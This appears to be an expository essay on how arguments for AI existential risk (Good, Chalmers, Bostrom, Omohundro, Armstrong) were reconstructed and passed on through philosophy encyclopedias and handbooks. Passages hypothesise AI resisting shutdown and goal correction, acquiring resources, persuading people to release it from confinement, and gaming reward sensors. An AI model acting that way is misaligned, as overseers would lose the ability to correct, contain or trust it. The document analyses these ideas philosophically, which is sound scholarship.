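# How the standard arguments for AI existential risk entered philosophy's encyclopedias, handbooks and citations

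## Argument reconstructions and the works that pass them on

Arguments for existential risk from artificial intelligence aim to show that advanced AI systems could wipe out humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its own future. As early as 1951, Alan Turing told a lecture audience that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, a remark that the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini quoted in an interview with Rutgers University. Careful philosophical statements came much later, and three have received most of the attention. In 2010 David Chalmers argued, in numbered premises, that there will be superintelligent machines unless something prevents it. In 2012 Nick Bostrom named two theses about the goals of such machines, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith presented an argument with six premises about AI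 systems that seek power.

Philosophers who write about "the argument" for AI risk now usually mean one of these reconstructions. A formulation is canonized when others come to cite, teach and attack it by default. Encyclopedias, handbooks and survey articles contribute a good deal to this process, which may be far from finished. Vincent Müller writes in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that the field as a whole probably still lacks canonical works.

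An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which can include futures in which people survive but never again decide anything important. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify. Alignment is the effort to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, though Müller uses the term more loosely, as another name for technical AI safety. A misaligned system has other goals, or behaves in ways its designers did not intend, and authors differ on exactly what counts as misaligned. Kirk-Giannini illustrates the difficulty of alignment with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. On this account, designers have to turn what they want into a mathematical function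 and hope that training produces the behaviour they had in mind.

### Putting an argument into premises

People rarely argue in premises. A friend says: "Don't lend Sam your car. Sam had an accident last year." Someone who wants to assess that advice might write it out like this:

1. Sam had an accident last year.
2. Anyone who had an accident last year is a careless driver.
3. You should not lend your car to a careless driver.
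4. So you should not lend your car to Sam.

This is a reconstruction, which restates an argument as explicit premises and a conclusion. The friend never stated premises 2 and 3. Whoever wrote the list added them because the conclusion does not follow without them. Gibbons and Kingsbury (2024), in *Reconstruction*, a chapter of a critical-thinking textbook, describe the job as cleaning up an argument until it is ready for assessment. Another part of the textbook, *Implicit premises*, explains that unstated steps need writing down because an assumption the arguer skips over can turn out to be the most controversial claim in the argument, as premise 2 plainly is here.

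The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The argument about Sam is valid but almost certainly unsound, since plenty of people have accidents without being careless. Perhaps a lorry hit Sam's car at a red light. Sam may still be a terrible driver, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. A critic who refutes one premise has therefore removed one reason for believing the conclusion, but hasn't shown that the conclusion is false.

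If an argument is valid, the probability that its conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. A reader who gives each of three premises a probability of 90 per cent must therefore give the conclusion at least 70 per cent, but the argument alone guarantees no more than that. Splitting one premise into three gives readers three claims to doubt instead of one, even if the reasoning hasn't changed.

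The friend's remark fits a second reconstruction just as well. Keep the first premise and the conclusion, and replace the middle:

- Your insurance does not cover a driver who had an accident last year.
- You should not lend your car to a driver whom your insurance does not cover.

The obvious reply to the first version is that the lorry driver was at fault. That reply is irrelevant to the second version, which calls for reading the policy. Someone who has seen only the first version will think the dispute is about Sam's driving, and may consider it settled once Sam is cleared. So the choice of premises strongly influences which objections look relevant, even before anyone raises one.

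Gibbons and Kingsbury hold that a reconstructor should read an arguer charitably without doing too much of the arguer's work, so that the result is still the arguer's own argument and not a better one. In *A New Approach to Charity*, the philosopher Trudy Govier finds that most writers who cite a principle of charity cite a stronger one, on which the interpreter should make the argument as rational as possible. She sees the same presumption in steelmanning, the practice of building the best version of an opponent's case before answering it, and defends a more moderate principle. The strong principle yields better arguments to examine, but they may be arguments nobody made. Whether the standard version of an AI argument is the strongest one is therefore a separate question from whether it is the version its author gave, and it may well be one but not the other.

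A reconstruction also depends on how tight the reasoning has to be. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, another chapter of Govier's book, discusses deductivism, the view that all good arguments are deductively valid. A deductivist keeps adding premises until the conclusion follows with certainty. Someone less strict could treat the friend's remark as some evidence, because an accident makes careless driving somewhat more likely, and that may be reason enough to keep the keys. Chalmers and Carlsmith made this decision for their readers by numbering their premises themselves, while Bostrom left more of it to others.

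### Encyclopedias, handbooks and survey journals

Five outlets matter most here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (IEP) are free, are written by academics, and date from 1995. Oxford University Press and Routledge publish handbooks, which are large volumes of chapters by different authors. Wiley's online journal *Philosophy Compass* publishes only survey articles.

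The SEP probably has the most authority among philosophers. Eric Schwitzgebel, who counts the works that its entries cite, calls it the leading source of review articles in mainstream Anglophone philosophy (*The 253 Most Cited Works in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, 2025). No book or paper on AI risk made his list. The SEP also has many readers outside the profession. Stanford News' *After 20 years, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy thrives on the web* (2015) reported over a million hits a week, citations in court cases, and an army chaplain in Iraq who wanted to assign the entry on war to soldiers. The IEP reports more than 8.2 million unique visitors a year for some 900 articles (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *About the IEP*). One figure counts hits and the other visitors, so they don't show which encyclopedia has more readers. The editors of both ask authors to write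 for advanced undergraduates and for scholars from outside the topic.

Handbooks are written for more advanced readers and reach fewer people. Oxford University Press' *Oxford Handbooks* describes the series as commissioned essays for scholars and graduate students. The press has over 1,400 of these volumes. Its *Oxford Handbooks Online Flyer* (2024) lists the ten that readers used most in 2023, including six in political science and none in philosophy. Routledge started its philosophy series in 2014 and, according to its announcement, reached the fiftieth title in 2020. Its online catalogue had grown to 99 titles by mid-2026.

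At the SEP, subject editors choose topics and invite authors, though they also consider proposals from volunteers. Authors normally need a doctorate and refereed publications on the subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy relies more on proposals from scholars, but its area editors also keep lists of topics they want and look for authors. Its *Help Sheet for Subject Area Editors* recommends searching a database of recent dissertations and adds that younger scholars tend to be more receptive than older ones. Handbook editors invite contributors for each volume. *Philosophy Compass* has section editors for each branch of philosophy and publishes about 100 surveys a year.

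All five have referees. At the SEP, a subject editor or an appointed reviewer reads each entry and each substantive update. IEP articles usually go to two specialists, who do not know the author's name, and the general editors keep a veto. *Philosophy Compass* reviews papers double-blind, according to its instructions to authors, reproduced by Wuhan University Library. Referees can catch a misquotation, but they are less likely to object that an author has picked the familiar version of an argument over a better one, since a survey's readers will expect the familiar version.

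Editorial rules affect what readers see more directly, above all at the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP). Its *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content* requires neutrality and asks that the balance of an entry reflect the balance in the literature. This is fair for a reference work, but it also helps make one formulation standard, because once most papers discuss that formulation, a neutral entry has to give it most of the room. Authors may not use an entry to raise their own unpublished objections. The bibliography is primarily for refereed work, and papers that exist only as self-archived preprints go into a separate list of internet resources. Carlsmith's argument first circulated as a report outside any journal, so for its first few years it belonged in that list.

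The SEP guidelines also discourage "person-driven" writing. Under them, authors should state ideas directly and put the citation in brackets at the end, rather than write long runs of sentences about who argued what. This makes the prose smoother, but it also makes it harder to tell where the original author's wording stops and the entry author's begins. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Guidelines for Authors* warns against large numbers of references and rules out forthcoming articles.

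Handbooks and *Philosophy Compass* give authors more freedom than the SEP does. Oxford University Press's *Oxford Handbooks Online* promises original arguments and an agenda for new research as well as a survey. According to a journal description carried by the bookseller Schweitzer, *Philosophy Compass* invites authors to present their "unique vision" of a topic and does not discourage controversy. A chapter or survey from these outlets may therefore contribute to the dispute it reports, and readers should not expect it to be as even-handed as the SEP requires.

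These works differ most in how they are revised. Authors for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) should update their entries every four to five years, and the editors can move an entry to the archives if its author fails to make a revision that valid criticism requires. The SEP also stores a fixed edition every quarter, so anyone can compare old and new wording. Müller's SEP entry on AI ethics first appeared in April 2020, going by the date in the University of Leeds' *Dr Vincent Müller publishes Stanford Encyclopedia Article on Ethics of AI*, and he rewrote it in 2026. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (IEP) has no fixed timetable for updates and posts no publication dates. Its authors must not use words like "recent" or "currently", because they will probably be out of place in seventy-five years. Its article on validity and soundness has no named author, only a notice that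 the editors are seeking someone to write a replacement. Journals do not usually update published articles, and handbook chapters generally stay unchanged until a new edition. Oxford puts chapters online before the printed book comes out, so one chapter can have two dates.

### Quoting, paraphrasing, rebuilding, naming

An author who draws on an earlier text can quote it, paraphrase it, reconstruct its argument or only name it. Suppose somebody writes up the advice about Sam. A quotation gives the friend's words, "Sam had an accident last year", so readers can see how little the friend claimed, though they still depend on whoever chose where the quotation starts and stops. A paraphrase introduces small changes. If "had an accident" becomes "is accident-prone", the paraphrase attributes to the friend an opinion about Sam's character that the friend didn't express.

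The two versions above rebuild the remark as premises and a conclusion, adding whatever the inference needs. Critics like rebuilt arguments because they can say exactly which premise they reject. But they may reject premise 2 and report that they have refuted the friend, who may have been thinking about the insurance. Readers learn the least when a work only names a source. They might read "Some advise against lending Sam the car", followed by a name and a year in brackets, and learn that somebody objected but not why.

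A single page of a survey might quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, reconstruct his argument from it and name six critics in one bracket. In a citation count, each of these is counted as one citation.

### The main texts

- 1965: I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*
- 2003: Nick Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*
- 2008: Stephen Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*
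- 2010: David Chalmers, *The Singularity*
- 2012: Nick Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will*
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*
- 2020: Vincent Müller, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the SEP (rewritten 2026)
- 2021: John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in the IEP
- 2021: Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*
- 2022: Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*
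- 2024: Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, *Artificial Intelligence*, in *Philosophy Compass*

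## 1965 to 2012: the intelligence explosion as numbered premises

The idea that Chalmers put into premises comes from a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper by the statistician I. J. Good that is mostly about how brains store memories and meanings. Good opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By this he meant a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

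Good gave no reason to expect the machine to be docile. He suggested that it might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that this value could be positive or negative. With such a machine, the human race might survive indefinitely or become redundant. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that Good had captured the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

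Good also moves quickly from what a machine could do to what would "unquestionably" happen. A machine that can design a better one may not want to, or somebody may stop it. He did consider a story in which a machine refuses because it fears for its job, and answered that it could gradually improve itself instead. He did not discuss the possibility that each machine improves on the last by less than the one before.

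### Why Chalmers used premises

By the time Chalmers took up the intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010), discussion of it had moved to internet forums, popular books and workshops. He attributed academic resistance to the idea's speculative flavour and thought the resistance was a shame. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York prompted him to work on the idea, and he acknowledged that others had already discussed most of his themes.

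He promised no knockdown arguments. He said he formalized the argument because, once a speculative thesis has premises and a conclusion, readers can see exactly what an opponent must deny and then ask what the opponent gives up by denying it.

Before stating any premises, Chalmers separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". If computers doubled in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers were themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take two years, the second one year, and the third six months. These intervals add up to four years, so speed would become infinite within that time if physics allowed it, which it doesn't. Either explosion could happen without the other. Chalmers used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, whether or not a speed explosion accompanied it.

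### The argument and its qualifiers

Chalmers defined three levels:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Good's machine far surpasses every person's intelligence from the start, which puts it closer to AI++ than to AI+. An AI+ may be only slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person, so its arrival is easier to believe in, but it leaves more of the increase in intelligence to explain.

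The first version of the argument has two premises:

1. AI+ will exist.
2. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist too.
3. So AI++ will exist.

Chalmers then divided the first step in two and added qualifications. The result is the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy later restated. With his names for the premises, it runs:

1. Equivalence premise: There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
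2. Extension premise: If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. Amplification premise: If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Conclusion: There will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which he also treats as within centuries, allowing perhaps one extra century. He chose these spans to be cautious. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

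A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, since people may lose interest in building AI+ or governments may ban it. A defeater must block the use of a capacity that already exists. Without this restriction the argument would be close to trivial, because almost anything will happen unless something prevents it. If intelligence turns out to have a ceiling just above the human level, the ceiling isn't a defeater, because an AI+ never had the capacity to build an AI++. Someone who expects such a ceiling has to reject the amplification premise and can't rely on the "absent defeaters" clause. The boundary isn't always sharp, and Chalmers admitted that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater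 or as a lack of capacity.

### Reaching human level

Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. One relies on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

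In step 1, a "machine" is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as every other organ of the body seems to be. For step 2, Chalmers claimed that a simulation can match the smallest physical processes to any degree of accuracy, and that simulating those processes is a way to emulate any machine. He also pointed to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems. Step 3 holds because an emulation would, by definition, behave roughly as a human does, and he took such behaviour to be enough for AI. The inference from having a capacity to using it rests on the definition of a defeater.

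Laying out the steps let Chalmers assign well-known critics of AI to them. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computing machine can match human thought. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be a classical computer. If the brain depends on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believed, engineers could perhaps build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might reproduce behaviour without having a mind. Chalmers set this aside by defining intelligence, for this argument, only in terms of behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The remaining critics are dualists who think that nonphysical processes help drive behaviour and can't be copied. Chalmers saw little evidence for this view but didn't regard the matter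 as entirely settled.

The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later examined the difficulty that anyone asking how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Our own evolution may therefore be poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. They suggested ways to address this, but Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), decided that the evolutionary argument should play a secondary role and the emulation argument the primary one.

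### From human level to superintelligence

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If AI comes from such a method, AI+ follows almost by definition, so the open question is whether AI will come from one. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming probably are extendible, because developers can usually improve an algorithm or run it for longer.

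Chalmers recognized that brain emulation poses a problem here. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent, so emulation, the method behind his main argument for AI, doesn't lead to AI+ by itself. He expected emulations to help researchers find an extendible method, for instance by running on faster hardware or by revealing how brains work. That is plausible, but it is an extra claim, and the argument relies on it more heavily once evolution is treated as secondary.

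The amplification premise restates Good's reasoning. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. One system counts as significantly more intelligent than another if it is at least δ ahead. Chalmers then reasoned as follows:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Absent defeaters, every AIₙ will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is significantly more intelligent than itself.
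3. If this sequence continues, it eventually reaches AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 could fail if adding δ repeatedly never reaches AI++, and Chalmers proposed ruling this out by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. The argument then depends almost entirely on step 2, which rests on what he named the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

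Good's paragraph fits two kinds of sequence in which machines build better machines, but only the first is an explosion. In the first, each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, so a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. In the second, the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the previous one, so intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it began, even if the sequence continues forever.

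Chalmers defended proportionality mainly by example. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is fairly small on the scale of all possible minds, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. The example shows that a small advantage can produce a much better product, but it supports the thesis only weakly, because the thesis requires the product to be a better designer and Turing's computer wasn't one. Chalmers also weakened the thesis so that it needs to hold only for some class of systems and for a limited number of generations. When David Thorstad later criticized the singularity hypothesis, he focused most on growth assumptions of this kind.

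A schoolteacher's parody, which Chalmers heard at a discussion in Berkeley and included in his 2012 reply, tests the same point. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which hardly anyone will believe. Chalmers answered that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can absorb. A defender of the original argument must explain why AI design is different. One fair answer is that a designer of machines can change the hardware, but the doubt about proportionality is harder to answer.

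### Measuring intelligence

Every version so far assumes that intelligence exists and can be measured and compared across very different systems. Chalmers adopted this as a simplification. He conceded that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. The scale therefore has to match what people ordinarily mean by a large gain in intelligence.

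He then rebuilt the argument without the word. Take some specific capacity G, such as programming ability. Let G(x) be how much of it a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. Chalmers called G self-amplifying, relative to us, on two conditions:

- G′(us) is greater than G(us), so that we can build something better at G than we are.
- Among the systems that descend from us in a line of rising G, a system with more G has at least proportionately more G′. If a has twice as much G as b, then G′(a) is at least twice G′(b).

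Let AI₀ be us, let AI₁ be a system with more G that we can create, and let δ now be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀). By the second condition, G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G′(AI₀). Since we can create AI₁, G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). So AI₁ can create an AI₂ whose G is at least δ times its own, AI₂ can do the same, and after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. Because δ is greater than 1, G passes any limit, absent defeaters.

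People may care about abilities such as doing science or waging war rather than about G itself. Chalmers therefore added a second capacity, H, and assumed only that a large enough increase in G brings H to any given level. This version does without general intelligence, but it keeps the proportionality thesis as the second condition on G. It also makes clear that a runaway gain in programming ability might never lead to a runaway gain in wisdom, for example.

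From the same analysis, Chalmers derived three kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles prevent any capacity from amplifying itself. There may be an upper limit near the human level, humans may be unable to start the process, or returns may diminish, which he considered the most serious of these obstacles. Correlation obstacles arise if G explodes but nothing people care about rises with it. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, and he judged the motivational ones most likely of all. However, when he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus among cadets and staff was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

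### Values and danger

The conclusion of the singularity argument is that superintelligence will exist, not that it will cause harm, so someone could accept every premise and welcome the result. Chalmers listed cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and the end of the human race among the dangers. He declined to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad.

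Chalmers defined defeaters to include disasters, and he allowed that artificial systems might cause a disaster. Oddly, all three premises would still be true if an AI+ destroyed civilization before anyone built an AI++, because the argument already permits exceptions for defeaters.

Chalmers discussed the dangers in later sections, without numbered premises. If a powerful AI+ or AI++ has the wrong values, he wrote, people can expect disaster by their own lights. They would have no reason to expect to survive in the long run even if the system cared about scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. Here he mostly assumed that intelligence and values are independent, a view he traced to David Hume. On Immanuel Kant's opposing view, a fully rational being is also fully moral, so an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but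 wasn't certain.

He advised starting from human brains if possible, because emulated or enhanced humans would probably keep human values. Failing that, he advised developers to give machines values friendly to humans and to study early systems inside simulated worlds, with as little information about the real world as possible. He didn't expect confinement to work for long, because an AI++ that could communicate with people would understand their psychology well enough to persuade them to release it.

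Getting from superintelligence to existential catastrophe therefore requires further premises about what the system will value and be able to do. Chalmers supplied material for both, but the argument named after him includes neither.

### The symposium

At the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Chalmers and the physicist Uziel Awret agreed that Chalmers's talk on the singularity would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal published the paper that year and two issues of commentaries in 2012. In his *Introduction* (2012), Awret credited Chalmers with the first detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity, and printed the three-premise version of the argument rather than the simpler one. When explaining AI++, he replaced Chalmers's mouse with an ant, which makes the promised gap look larger. In 2016 Awret edited a book, *The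 Singularity: Could Artificial Intelligence Really Out-Think Us?*, that reprinted Chalmers's paper.

Philosophers, AI researchers and a few others, including an economist and a psychiatrist, wrote 26 commentaries. In his reply, Chalmers counted about four that treated a singularity as likely, eleven that leaned that way or were at least sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were outright sceptical. His tally omits a commentary by the philosopher Richard Brown. The organizers had solicited many of the commentaries, so the tally does not show what philosophers in general believed.

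The sharpest early complaint came from the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, outside the symposium. He heard Chalmers speak in New York before the paper came out, and objected that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and had based his case on extrapolating computer power. The published paper defines all three terms. When the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield complained in the symposium that "singularity" had no definition, Chalmers pointed her to his first sentence. These answers meet only part of Pigliucci's objection. He thought "intelligent" was just as obscure, and "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" is no clearer. The version with G and H is the better reply because it doesn't use that word.

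In *The Singularity, Again*, Brown answered Pigliucci's objection about extrapolation by saying that the case rests on what evolution achieved, not on the growth of computing power. Chalmers's paper supports Brown on the first premise, human-level AI, because Chalmers names software as the main bottleneck there and calls hardware trends a poor guide. But for the extension premise Chalmers pointed out that new computer products soon make old ones obsolete, and for "soon after" he relied on faster hardware. Pigliucci was therefore wrong about the first premise but had a fair point about the other two.

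Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, attacked the amplification premise. He called the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, since every step must be at least δ. That is correct, but McDermott can accept the definitions and still deny that each machine will produce a successor that far ahead. Chalmers granted that this was a real question but added that hundreds of AI+ systems working at enormous speed would come close to AI++ even if each were near the limit of intelligence.

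The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary AI can't lead to AI++, because a system that can compute only what an ordinary computer can will never create one that computes more. Chalmers answered that AI++ doesn't require a more powerful class of computation. If humans belong to the ordinary class, then so do mice and Einstein, and the class may also include systems far more intelligent than Einstein. Bringsjord would need a reason to think that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence for that class, and he gave none.

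Chalmers had wanted anyone who rejected the singularity to say which premise was false, and he called the attempt partially successful. He found that three of the seven outright sceptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, engaged with the arguments in detail, while the other four expressed doubts without really doing so. He was also mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. According to Awret's summary, however, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argues that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which directly challenges the thesis. Chalmers's reply to Aleksander instead discusses whether people must understand themselves completely before they can build something more intelligent.

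## 2003 to 2014: Bostrom's two theses and his book

Chalmers's premises end once superintelligence exists and don't address what it would want. Bostrom (2003) had taken up that question seven years earlier in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a six-page paper he described as a cartoonish sketch. Its best-known example, a machine that makes paperclips, appears twice. The first time, it illustrates that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or it might want only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. The second time, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in the machine's goal system, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The journalist Angela Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*,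 reported that Bostrom meant the example to expose the habit of picturing such machines as clever maths nerds.

The 2003 paper is more hopeful than Bostrom's later writing on the subject. He thought that the first superintelligence might well have no rivals and be able to defeat any attempt to stop it, so the outcome would depend on the goal its designers gave it. He argued that this goal would last, because an agent whose top goal is X would not change itself to want Y if that made X less likely. In 2003 he found this reassuring, since a truly friendly machine would stay friendly. He advised building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect people from other dangers such as nanotechnology. In 2012 he used the same reasoning to explain why a machine with a bad goal would resist correction.

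### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro turned remarks of this kind into a general theory. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He illustrated them with a chess-playing robot in a ten-minute talk, and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

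Omohundro's robot wants to win games of chess. It can't win any more games if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. More computing power would help it play, so it will try to get more, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts. Changing its own code to learn faster would help it in every later game, but a careless change might alter what it wants, so it will try to make its goal explicit and protect it. Omohundro concluded that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

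Omohundro supported the general claim with an argument from economics. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and use up its fuel. A machine able to inspect its own design will try to remove such faults, and in the limit will act like an economist's rational agent, which maximizes a single numerical measure of how good outcomes are. He allowed exceptions. A machine could deliberately acquire a taste for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, to deter attackers.

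Bostrom later credited Omohundro with pioneering work and adopted his idea, but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that a person feels and may resist. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but we don't call that a drive. Omohundro kept the word in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), but explained that it meant instrumental subgoals that appear in many different systems.

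### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave both of his theses their first formal wording. He stated the orthogonality thesis in two sentences. The first describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The second explains that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) kept this explanation word for word but dropped the reference to axes and the phrase "freely vary".

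Bostrom asks readers to imagine a graph whose axes, intelligence and final goals, are orthogonal, or at right angles, and on which each point stands for a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), could not find a definition of "final goal" in Bostrom's book and supplied a similar one.

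"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can alter itself will not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" limits the thesis to what is logically possible, so it assigns no probability to any combination of intelligence and goal. A footnote in the 2012 article adds that people who know how to build a superintelligence may still find it hard to give it a chosen goal.

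Bostrom's main reason for the thesis is that the search for a good plan works equally well whatever the plan is for. Most of his discussion answers one objection, that a sufficiently intelligent being would come to hold moral beliefs and that these beliefs would then change what it wanted. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and if he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume, so he offered three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

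- An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any moral belief.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it.
- Someone might build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and excellent planning is all that "intelligence" means in the thesis. This is a fair reply, but it makes the thesis narrower than it sounds. A philosopher who believes that full rationality includes moral insight can accept it without changing that view. The definition also leaves out general wisdom, which Bostrom had included in "superintelligence" in 2003. He chose the narrow definition because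 planning skill determines what a machine can do to the world, whether or not anyone would call it wise.

### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the longest early defence of the thesis. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), he conceded that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals concern the agent's own intelligence and others would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He defended a restricted version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. He also set aside the question of how goals and intelligence change together as an agent develops.

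His defence has three stages, and the first concerns agents that could exist at all. AIXI is a theoretical ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal it is given. No real computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined it designing the best agent that a real computer could run. If AIXI is given any goal G, it will design an efficient agent that pursues G. Anyone who denies that such an agent can exist must also hold that a human society with huge resources and a million years to try would fail to build one.

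Armstrong then turned to human-level systems that people might build. Human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a brain emulation would have the goals of the person it copied. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task the gunman sets, and Armstrong suggested building one system that contains both the gunman and the hostage.

The last stage concerns superintelligence, where he thought the thesis most vulnerable, since creating one might steer every system towards the same few goals. Armstrong replied that designers who wanted goal G would do all they could to prevent this, as would a self-improving system that already had it. He added that if people could build an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask the oracle which action best serves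 G and then take it.

The AIXI stage works only for goals that a reward signal can measure, and Armstrong set aside the difficulties of measurement. They matter less for counting paperclips than for something like human happiness, where a machine might learn to raise the sensor's reading regardless of whether people are happy. Omohundro had made a similar point about a chess robot that raises the number in its record of wins. Armstrong's case is therefore stronger for simple, pointless goals than for goals people would want a machine to have.

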